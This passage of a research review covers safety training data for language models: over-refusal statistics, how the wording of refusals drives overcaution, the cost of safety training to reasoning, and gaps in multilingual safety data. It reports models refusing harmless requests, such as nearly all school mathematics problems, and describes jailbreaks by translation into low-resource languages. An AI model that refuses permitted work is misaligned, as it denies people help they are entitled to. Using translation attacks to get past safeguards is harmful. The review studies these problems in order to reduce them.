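| Everyday chat requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Hard *OR-Bench* prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

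The model trained on the matched examples did far better on harmless prompts but was somewhat less safe, although there were almost ninety times fewer of these examples. The paper describes the resulting refusal rates as below the starting level, but its figures for this model are all above it. The model still refused 59% of hard borderline prompts, which is badly over-cautious.

The results for generic examples are so extreme that they may be due more to the training settings than to Alpaca. A model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions refused nearly every mathematics problem, which is odd. The training formula weights refusals and harmless answers separately, so a small set of refusals can have a large effect, and their weight may have been too high here. With reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning, the model trained with generic examples refused no mathematics problems. It still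 refused 98.5% of the hard *OR-Bench* prompts, compared with 57.1% for the model trained with matched examples, so matched examples kept their advantage on borderline prompts.

Better evidence comes from varying how closely the harmless examples match the harmful ones. The team had GPT-4o rewrite the matched prompts, dropping one detail in the first set of rewrites and any number of details in the second. The model refused 21% of everyday chat requests with the original matched prompts, 55% with the first set of rewrites and 60% with the second. The share of harmful requests that it answered fell from 8% to about 4%.

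Matched examples may help mainly with prompts on the same subject. López-Ávila and colleagues built pairs of political prompts, one harmless and one harmful, on the same topic. One pair had a question about the Australian Border Force's role in refugee policy and a request to argue that its conduct was malicious. They added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the political refusals. On new pairs, the refusal rate fell from 32.9% to 4.2% for harmless prompts, but only from 91.9% to 87.7% for harmful ones.

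In a separate comparison, the team added checked versions of these examples to a mix that already contained general harmless data. Refusals of the harmless political prompts fell from 53.0% to 4.6%, but refusals on *XSTest*, which has little to do with political persuasion, stayed at 13.2%. The pattern was the same for a second model. To reduce over-refusal more widely, the team also generated nearly 12,000 harmless prompts of 18 types, including figures of speech, historical questions and professional uses of words like "morphine", and these lowered refusals on *XSTest*.

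The source of the answers may also matter. For one set of 5,000 harmless prompts, the team replaced another model's answers with Qwen3-8B's own. *XSTest* refusals after four passes fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, and unsafe answers rose modestly. A model probably has to change less to learn from answers in its own style. But the team also checked that none of the new answers was a refusal, which it hadn't done for the old ones, so it is unclear which change helped.

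### How refusals are worded

The changes so far concern which examples go into the mix, but Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the same prompts in the same proportions and changed only the answers to harmful requests. These answers usually open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a reason. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary instructions, using several versions of the safety answers.

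The table shows results for two of the models. Refusals here include partial or overly cautious answers. The harmful requests come from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark.

| Safety answers in training | Llama, safe *XSTest* prompts refused | Mistral, safe *XSTest* prompts refused | Llama, harmful requests answered | Mistral, harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reason | 61% | 51% | 2% | 0% |
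| Reason, then stock phrase | 40% | 40% | 4% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 52% | 44% | 2% | 1% |
| Reason only | 29% | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the request | 20% | 17% | 5% | 8% |

Removing the stock phrase halved over-refusal, and making the reason specific to the request reduced it further. When asked how to blow up a house, the Llama model trained only on reasons warned that this is illegal and dangerous, and suggested a licensed professional for problems with the home. It gave instructions for blowing up a balloon, whereas the model trained with stock phrases refused both requests.

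The reason-only models answered a few more plainly harmful requests, but on four benchmarks of jailbreaks and other harmful prompts, they did no worse on average than models trained on full refusals. Kim and Kim found the same ordering when they used more safety data.

Two further tests on Llama suggest that repeating the same phrase across answers causes much of the over-refusal. When Kim and Kim replaced the stock phrase with fifteen different wordings, over-refusal fell from 61% to 45%. When they added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of each reason-only answer, over-refusal rose from 29% to 56%, even though the phrase isn't a refusal.

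They also tried adding the refusal phrase only to training answers for prompts that contained a particular word. Adding it for "shoot" raised refusals of harmless "shoot" prompts from 12% to 28% and changed refusals little in most other groups. The result for "money" is less clear, because adding the phrase for "money" raised refusals of harmless "money" prompts from 40% to 64%, but adding it for any of the other four words also raised them to 58%. Each group had only 50 test prompts.

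The wording of safety examples affected refusals even without fine-tuning. Kim and Kim gave an untuned Llama model a few sample exchanges to imitate, two of which dealt with safety. The model refused 48% of safe *XSTest* prompts when those two used stock refusals followed by reasons, and 19% when they gave reasons alone.

### Why refusals spread to harmless prompts

The odds calculation can't be the whole explanation, because it applies only to requests whose wording leaves the sender's intent open, and the wording of most *XSTest* prompts makes the right answer clear. The odds also can't explain Kim and Kim's results, because every version had the same share of harmful prompts. These models seem to refuse too much largely because they learned a crude rule from a short round of fine-tuning.

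Models refuse some harmless prompts partly because those prompts resemble the ones they were trained to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* trained Llama 3 on refusals alone, after which the model refused every matched harmless prompt, up from 4% before training, and 96% of the loosest rewrites. In a run that included harmless data and gave refusals less weight, it refused 71% of the matched prompts and 45% of the loosest rewrites, so refusals faded with distance from the training data. In the model's internal representations, the everyday requests it refused were closer to the matched prompts than the ones it answered were. This fits Lu and colleagues' explanation that training on one prompt changes the answers to similar ones.

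Starting every safety answer the same way probably teaches the model a cruder rule for when to refuse. The model can greatly reduce its training loss just by learning when to produce that opening, and an alarming word in the prompt is often enough to predict it. If the answer gives a reason that names the request, the model has to use what the user asked to predict that reason.

Kim and Kim looked for signs of this inside the Llama model. After training with stock phrases, the model was more certain of its first token on both harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes. They also checked by hand which parts of 79 safe *XSTest* prompts most influenced the model. These were meaningful parts of the request in 78 cases for the reason-only model, but in only 7 for the model trained with stock phrases. In 48 of the latter model's cases, the main influence was a risky-sounding word.

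A failed experiment by the *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* team also suggests that the opening of an answer matters. Before fine-tuning on refusals, the team tried preference tuning on an earlier version of the model, using a good refusal and a harmful answer for each prompt. Training accuracy reached almost 100%, meaning that tuning shifted probability towards the refusal in nearly every pair. But when the model wrote its own answers, it refused none of 16 harmful test prompts. The team's explanation is that comparing two complete answers does not determine which first token the model will choose.

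### How far to trust the numbers

The experiments lead to conflicting advice about what makes a good safety example. Zhang and colleagues favour the answers that most strongly resemble refusals, while Kim and Kim's results favour answers without refusal phrases. The advice conflicts largely because the two teams had different goals. Zhang and colleagues chose examples to lower the attack success rate, and found that over-refusal tended to rise as that rate fell.

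Over-refusal benchmarks can also give conflicting results. In tests by Li and colleagues, the Llama model trained on all of WildJailbreak refused 6.4% of safe prompts on *XSTest* but 48.7% on the FalseReject benchmark. The model trained on the team's own small dataset refused 34.8% on *XSTest* and 10.5% on FalseReject. A developer could therefore make either dataset look better by choosing the benchmark. The small dataset may have done well on FalseReject because the team modelled its method for generating harmless prompts on the one behind that benchmark.

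Automated judges add their own errors. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* counts refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". That method would record many safe answers from Kim and Kim's reason-only models as successful attacks. Kim and Kim instead used a large Llama model as the judge and found that it agreed well with human raters. In the Manacá project, a simple text check marked 6 of 218 answers to harmful prompts as failures to refuse, but a manual review found only one harmful answer. On another benchmark, the team's judge, a Claude model, declined to score two of the six safety prompts whatever the answer was.

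Few teams repeated their training runs. López-Ávila and colleagues repeated theirs for three mixes, and refusal rates on *XSTest* varied by up to 8 percentage points between runs that differed only in random seed. That variation is small compared with a rise from 2% to 74%, but large enough to reverse the order of two recipes a few points apart. The Manacá scan had one run for each mix.

Nearly all these results also come from open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, usually after one short round of fine-tuning. The trends may hold for larger models, and Kim and Kim report that theirs held at other sizes, but the best mixing ratios probably won't. For example, the Manacá team's recommendation of 40% to 50% general data comes from a dedicated safety stage, so it doesn't directly apply to a general fine-tuning mix like *Olmo 3* Instruct's.

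## Effects of safety data on reasoning and other abilities

Safety training can also change how well a model answers the requests it doesn't refuse. Researchers call a decline an alignment tax or a safety tax. "Alignment tax" is the older and broader term. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

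Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, coined the narrower term for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it exactly. If $J_r(\theta_0)$ is a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems before safety training and $J_r(\theta)$ its score afterwards, the tax is

$$\mathcal{T}_r = \max\big(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\big).$$

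This definition counts a gain as zero, whereas *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the plain difference. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) instead uses the term "safety cost", which covers any loss of usefulness on harmless requests, including needless refusals. The losses below are plain differences in average benchmark scores, in percentage points.

### How a cost could arise

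In a training run of fixed length, safety examples displace other data, such as mathematics problems. This probably has little effect on other abilities when safety examples make up 4% to 5% of the data, as in *Olmo 3*'s fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect on general abilities from adding synthetic alignment data to an existing pretraining mix.

Training on safety can also overwrite skills the model already has. Suppose one training step combines an update for safety with an update for reasoning. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two losses, and $\eta$ the size of the step. Sun and colleagues show that, compared with a step for reasoning alone, adding the safety update costs approximately

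$$-\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle.$$

Training on safety data weakens reasoning when the safety gradient $g_s$ conflicts with the reasoning gradient $g_r$, and improves it when the two agree. Sun and colleagues remove the part of $g_s$ that opposes $g_r$ before each training step. They report no loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

A model trained on short refusals may learn to reason less. If every safety example goes straight from the question to a one-line decision, the model could also start skipping steps on problems that need pages of working.

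Most experiments add a separate safety stage to a finished reasoning model, so they can detect overwriting and shortened reasoning but provide little evidence about displacement.

### The first safety tax experiment

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful prompts with safe answers, making five passes through the data. They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In their sample from SafeChain, an existing dataset, another model reasons at length about each request before answering.

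| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH500 (mathematics) | Average | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

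Training on the short refusals lowered the model's score by 31 points and left it worse than it had been before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points but left the model much less safe than DirectRefusal did. On GPQA, two other 32-billion-parameter models each lost about 15 points with DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, one lost 1 point and the other lost 8 without becoming any safer.

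Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems "unavoidable", at least when safety training follows reasoning training. But every prompt in both datasets was harmful, so the share of harmful prompts can't explain why one dataset reduced reasoning performance over four times as much as the other.

### Smaller losses in later studies

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) also used 1,000 harmful prompts and found a much smaller loss. The team started with about 41,000 prompts and had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, reason about each one with the relevant safety policy provided. GPT-4o scored the results, and the team kept 1,000 that had top marks and covered eight categories of harm.

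They fine-tuned five models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The average attack success rate fell from 46% to 6%. Reasoning scores fell by 1.1 points on average, ranging from a loss of 3.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model to a gain of 1.3 for the largest, with 32 billion. The five models gained an average of 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with about 12,000 questions, so there was no sign of lost knowledge.

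When Xie and colleagues trained a different 7-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, however, it lost 17 points. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was five times as high as Wang and colleagues'. That may explain much of the difference, though the model and the test conditions could matter too. Before safety training, their model scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of a similar model without reasoning training, perhaps because they cut answers off at 5,000 tokens.

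In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the newer Qwen3 models and on older models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They also tried a method they developed, in which the model writes its own safety data. For harmful prompts, they added an instruction to refuse, let the model reason, and kept the answers that a safety classifier accepted. The table shows average scores on four reasoning benchmarks.

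| Model | Before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 45.0 | 40.6 | 39.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.9 | 64.0 | 60.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.5 | 74.3 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.1 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 57.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 69.2 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 69.6 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 67.7 | 62.9 | 64.1 | 67.6 |

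The largest loss Lee and colleagues found from DirectRefusal is under 5 points, compared with 31 in the original experiment. Within the Qwen3 family, the loss shrinks to zero as the models get larger. But Lee and colleagues used low-rank updates, which change far less of the model, so newer models aren't necessarily more resistant.

### The style and source of the answers

These studies often change the prompts, the answers and the training method together, but Xie and colleagues changed only the answers. They had a model restate each chain of thought and answer in its own words, then trained that same model on the restated versions with the same prompts and settings.

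Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8. Training on the original DirectRefusal answers lowered the average to 18.5, and training on the reworded ones lowered it to 48.7. Rewording therefore prevented about three quarters of the loss but made the model slightly less safe, with an attack success rate of 3.7% instead of 0.5%. With R1-ACT, another safety dataset, rewording raised the final score from 21.1 to 42.3, but with STAR-1 only from 40.7 to 44.1.

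Some of the apparent loss in reasoning ability may be over-refusal. Xie and colleagues found that the trained models relied heavily on stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question" on *XSTest*. They think this repetition also explains why the models' answers to mathematics problems changed so much. A model that refuses to solve an equation is marked wrong, though it may still be able to solve it.

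Lee and colleagues tested whether leaving out the reasoning does harm by removing the chain of thought from the model's own refusals and keeping everything else, including full reasoning on harmless prompts. The R1-distilled Llama model scored 64.1 instead of 67.6, and the smallest Qwen3 model 42.0 instead of 44.0. Removing the reasoning did lower scores, but by too little to account for a 31-point loss. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that short or template-based reasoning can make a model about as safe as long reasoning does, so developers may not need long chains of thought for safety itself.

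Which model writes the answers can matter more than how long they are. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on answers from a weaker R1-distilled model of similar size, Qwen3's reasoning score dropped by 22.6 points. Imitating a weaker model can't fully explain the drop, because Qwen3 ended up about 11 points below the R1-distilled model's original score.

### The training method

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data and changed how the model learned from it. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix $W$. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes $W$ and learns a small correction,

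$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the correction's strength. With $r=1$, each matrix can change in only one direction. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, this was enough to make the model about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while reasoning stayed close to its original level.

Their explanation is that refusing takes only a few directions, while reasoning uses many. In a simplified linear model, they prove that full fine-tuning on a new task can destroy the old skill completely. With low-rank updates, the error on the old task is at most about

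$$C\cdot\frac{\Delta}{d},$$

where $C$ is the error of a model that has lost the skill entirely, $\Delta$ is the number of directions allowed beyond what the new task needs, and $d$ measures how many directions the old skill uses. With two spare directions and a skill spread over 100, the error is at most about 2% of $C$. The proof assumes that the two tasks depend on unrelated features of the input, which is doubtful for real requests.

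The theory predicts that LoRA protects simpler skills less well. Consistent with this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that it failed to give a good trade-off on a small model without reasoning training, but *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that LoRA preserves performance in such models. Results for reasoning models also conflict. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by roughly 20% when LoRA was combined with SafeChain on four reasoning models, even though the training mix included reasoning problems. Lee and colleagues saw no loss with the same combination on an R1-distilled 7-billion-parameter model, so the effect evidently depends a great deal on the details of training.

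*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of learning from SafeChain's prompts, all with full fine-tuning. In the method the paper proposes, the model writes its own answers during training. A frozen copy of the model, instructed to refuse harmful requests or help with harmless ones, then supplies target probabilities for each next token. The table averages the results over five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

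| Training | Attack success rate | Reasoning and coding score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 68.3 |
| Another model's answers | 41.3% | 63.8 |
| The model's own answers, written beforehand | 17.2% | 64.8 |
| The model's own answers, written during training | 12.5% | 67.9 |

The last method nearly eliminates the average loss, probably because it leaves most tokens alone, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains on every token. The copy and the model differ mainly in the first ten tokens of an answer to a harmful prompt, which determine whether the model helps or refuses. *EOPSA* (2026) similarly found 80% of the training signal in about 8% of tokens, and was able to limit updates to about 2% of them.

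### The skew itself

None of these comparisons measures how much the unusual mix of prompts reduces a model's other abilities. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues compare a safety-trained model with the same model before training. This design controls for the model's earlier abilities, but it doesn't separate the effect of safety data from damage that five passes through some other small dataset would also have done.

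To isolate the effect of the skew, a developer would train copies of one model on equally large datasets that differ only in their share of harmful prompts. One dataset should contain only ordinary prompts, and the same model should write all the answers, at similar lengths. Fu and colleagues came close to this design by training models on 8 to 128 harmful prompts with one to ten times as many harmless ones. However, for this experiment they report only a combined score for safety and over-refusal, and they changed the total amount of data along with the mix.

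Indirect evidence suggests that skewing training data toward safety does little harm to reasoning and other abilities. Training on STAR-1, which consists entirely of harmful prompts, lowered scores by about 1 point when the learning rate was low. Most of the loss from training on DirectRefusal disappeared when Xie and colleagues changed the answers, and also when Xue and Mirzasoleiman changed the method, though both kept the same prompts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, also concludes that the evidence doesn't justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

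### Gains outside safety

Some models appear to reason better after safety training, but the evidence for the most impressive gains is weak. All six methods that Lee and colleagues tried on Qwen3 8B raised its average score, mainly because its GPQA score rose from 50.7 to between 57.8 and 61.2. Fu and colleagues measured the same model's GPQA score at 58.8 before any safety training, and all three of their methods lowered it. The gain that Lee and colleagues found was therefore probably due to an unusually low baseline measurement. The smallest R1-distilled model gained 3.5 points, mostly from AIME, which has only 30 questions.

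The evidence of real gains may be stronger for reinforcement learning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning across several model families, while supervised fine-tuning made reasoning worse. When Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the smallest Qwen3 model for safe answers, its reasoning score rose by less than one point.

All these results concern accuracy. They don't show whether safety data makes a model's probabilities less well calibrated.

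### Loss per thousand examples

The table collects results from full fine-tuning. The benchmarks differ between studies, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Study | Safety data | Examples | Models | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 1 | −39.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 1 | −30.9 |
| Xie and colleagues | STAR-1 | 1,000 | 1 | −17.1 |
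| Huang and colleagues | SafeChain | 1,000 | 1 | −7.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | SafeChain | 1,000 | 2 | −1.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | STAR-1 | 1,000 | 5 | −1.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | SafeChain | 40,000 | 2 | −2.5 |
| Fu and colleagues | SafeChain | about 40,000 | 5 | −4.5 |

Training on 1,000 safety examples lowered scores by 1 to 39 points, while training on 40,000 lowered them by 2.5 to 4.5, so there is no general figure for the loss per example. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number of SafeChain examples from 1,000 to 40,000 lowered scores by only about one more point.

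Training on short refusals can lower accuracy much faster. Xie and colleagues found that accuracy dropped from 56.6% with 100 DirectRefusal examples to 16.4% with 600. In another of their experiments, accuracy was 29.0% with 600 unaltered DirectRefusal examples, so even the same amount of the same data can lower accuracy by quite different amounts.

Developers may be able to avoid much of the loss by using less safety data. Xie and colleagues cut the attack success rate from 62% to between 2% and 12% with just 10 examples from any of three datasets. But those models still refused 48% to 70% of the safe prompts on *XSTest*, so using this little data does not solve over-refusal.

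## Gaps in coverage from synthetic prompts, languages and annotators

A training mix can contain a hundred thousand safety prompts and still have too few examples of some important kinds of request. Coverage depends on how developers produced the prompts, which languages they used and who decided what was harmful. Models now write many of the prompts, usually starting from English, and often label them too.

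### How developers generate safety prompts

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the start-up Astroware AI, describes one generation process in detail. HaloGuard is a guard model, a classifier that screens requests before they reach a chatbot.

Astroware began by writing 46 policies, 29 on harms and 17 on ordinary topics, and dividing them into 2,940 subcategories. The entry for arson also lists innocent topics that a classifier might confuse with it, such as fire investigation.

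A model then writes prompts for each subcategory, varying the framing, level of detail and format. Models tend to write tidier prompts than people do, so the pipeline gives the model real prompts and asks it to copy their length and tone. Even so, the results were usually longer than requested, and Astroware compensated by asking for shorter ones.

Each harmful subcategory also has harmless counterparts on the same topic with similar vocabulary. Of the 1.26 million prompts in the finished dataset, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful category, and 17% are ordinary. The large share of harmless prompts is consistent with the Manacá experiment, in which more general data reduced over-refusal.

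Synthetic prompts also need filtering, because a model asked to write or translate a harmful prompt sometimes refuses, and the refusal can end up in the dataset as if a user had written it. Astroware found a Swahili refusal that its English filter had missed. Over a quarter of one model's Yoruba translations repeated the same words over and over.

A synthetic prompt's label usually comes from the instructions used to generate it. If the pipeline requested a harmful prompt, the result is labeled harmful unless a checking model classifies it differently. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) generated a multilingual dataset, MSafeTemp, and had safety experts in 11 languages check its labels. The experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because a softened or fictional version of a harmful prompt still seemed harmful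 to them. A model trained to answer all the "harmless" prompts would therefore learn to answer some that experts consider harmful.

### Diversity and realism

Large synthetic datasets can come from fairly few ideas. HaloGuard's data has about 430 prompts per subcategory, and MSafeTemp has more than a million training prompts, all derived from 2,500 English ones. Byrd and Lipton's results suggest that adding new examples changes a network's decisions more than giving old ones extra weight, but it is unclear how far a reworded prompt counts as a new example.

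Researchers often measure diversity with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. For $n$ prompts with embeddings $e_i$, the average distance between pairs is

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big).$$

Suppose a dataset has 20 unrelated questions, each in 500 wordings. If wordings of the same question are at distance 0 and unrelated questions are at distance 1, about one pair in 20 has distance 0, so $D$ is about 0.95. Ten thousand unrelated questions would score 1, so $D$ hardly distinguishes 20 questions from 10,000.

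*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) uses a similar measure to compare real and synthetic conversations, though not for safety. It extracts facts about each user and measures how much users differ. Randomly chosen *WildChat* users were not always more diverse than those in recent synthetic datasets, but a group of 5,000 selected for variety was more diverse than those in all of the synthetic datasets. Real logs thus contain variety that a random sample can miss. Real conversations were also noisier, and extracting valid facts from them was considerably harder, so tests on synthetic conversations may overstate a model's ability.

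*Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a model generated more varied harmful content when it was given invented personas. The content was also more varied than most of the eight existing benchmarks it was compared with. Those benchmarks aren't samples of user traffic, so the comparison is evidence of diversity but not of realism. In interviews for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), practitioners most often wanted both diversity and realism, and many doubted that synthetic data could closely match the real distribution.

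### Constitutional Classifiers on real traffic

Anthropic trained classifiers on synthetic data and has run them on its users' conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen the model's answers. They began with a "constitution" listing permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The team removed accidental refusals, then added translations, paraphrases and model-written jailbreaks. They also used harmless data, which came from contractors rather than production traffic.

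The prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai because the team had prioritized resistance to attacks. For the next version, the team greatly expanded the list of permitted content, added more variations and adjusted the thresholds. This version, with rules about chemical weapons only, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in a test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 random conversations, or about 19.

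In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor, which judges each answer together with the request. In December 2025 they ran it on production traffic in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would have done, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against it and found one serious weakness.

| System | Rules | Production traffic refused or flagged |
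|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN weapons | about 44% |
| Improved version | CBRN weapons | about 1.74% |
| Improved version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Similar two-classifier design, retested in 2026 | CBRN weapons | 0.073% |
| Successor | CBRN weapons | 0.050% |

Synthetic data can evidently teach a classifier to recognise a narrow set of dangers without disturbing most users, but real conversations helped too. Cunningham and colleagues set the retested design's thresholds to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on *WildChat*, which is probably a major reason why it refused so much less than the 2025 versions. However, the *WildChat* rate only roughly predicted the rate on Anthropic's traffic. The retested design refused 0.073% of that traffic, and another classifier with the same *WildChat* rate refused 0.038%.

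A low refusal rate doesn't mean that most refusals are correct. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million requests produce 500 flags. If only 10 of those requests seek help with a pathogen, as in the invented chatbot's traffic, and nothing else is dangerous, at least 490 of the flags are mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more for chemistry questions, so the average understates the effect on chemists. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data "more representative of production traffic" might improve the classifiers further.

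### Safety data that starts in English

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing, and that even languages with plenty of text received little attention. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) searched for work on languages with little training text and kept only 50 of roughly 1,500 papers.

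The English share of a dataset can understate the influence of English. About 38% of the HaloGuard prompts with a language tag are in English, but the rest are translations from English into 46 languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that guard models covering 17 and 119 languages also rely substantially on safety data machine-translated from English.

Translating English data carries over the harms it already covers but adds no local ones. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a model that told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. Someone writing a hazard list in English would be unlikely to think of those products.

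Translation can also create a false pattern. In an early version of HaloGuard, Astroware translated only the harmful prompts. The classifier then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty, because all the Chinese in its training data was harmful. Astroware corrected this by translating the harmless counterparts as well.

### Differences in safety between languages

*All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four models and found that all of them gave more unsafe answers in other languages than in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites another 2023 study in which translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages raised the attack success rate on GPT-4 from under 1% to 79%.

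Newer models vary more. Lee, Maurya and colleagues repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models for *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a project by Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute. On average, answers were unsafe 24.5% of the time in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. That gap could be due to chance, but individual models differed widely. The unsafe rate in low-resource languages was 0.3 points lower for Claude Opus 4.5, but 2.8 points higher for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) also found a gap for that Llama model, which gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages. A small classifier labeled the answers, so the exact rate is uncertain.

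*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that guardrails were weaker in English than in low-resource languages for 22 of 61 model configurations. Neuwinger and colleagues tested open models on 200 harmful English prompts and on versions of them in up to 60 languages. Some were translations, while others named local groups, places or events. The table also shows how often the models refused matching harmless prompts.

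| Model | Attack success rate, English originals | Attack success rate, translated | Attack success rate, local references | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
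| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |

Olmo looks perfectly safe in English but fails on about one in seven translated prompts. Its predecessor, *Olmo 3* Instruct, was fine-tuned on about 110,000 safety prompts. If the newer recipe is similar, Olmo is a clear example of a model trained on plenty of safety data that doesn't adequately cover other languages. The over-refusal figures are probably too high, since the experts disagreed with about a third of the labels that marked prompts as harmless.

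When the wording stayed the same, generic attacks and attacks with local references led to about equally many failures, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that either version elicited appeared with both. A developer who tests only translations would miss many of the failures that local references expose.

A low rate of harmful answers can also reflect poor ability in a language. In the main *ROK-FORTRESS* test, answers to Korean prompts scored about 10 points lower than answers to English ones on a 100-point scale of harm. But the Korean answers were about half as long, so some may have scored lower because they contained less detail. When the team replaced the elaborate prompts with short, direct requests, the difference shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones.

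### Over-refusal and weaker answers outside English

*Who Pays More for Safety?* compares four models with copies that had their refusal behaviour removed. This separates the effect of safety training from the model's general ability in a language. A judge model read both answers to harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts in English and five other languages. The cost in language $L$ is

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{the judge prefers the copy's answer} \mid L).$$

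Safety training generally had a larger downside in other languages than in English, and in most of them it also gave less protection. In Chinese, it gave about as much protection as in English but still had a larger downside in most models. Qwen3 had a small downside in some languages only because its safety training had little effect there.

Refusals explained most of the loss of usefulness on the hardest prompts. On the others, both versions usually answered, but the safety-trained model's answers were less useful, mainly because they contained fewer practical steps and covered less. A test that only counts refusals would miss this drop in answer quality.

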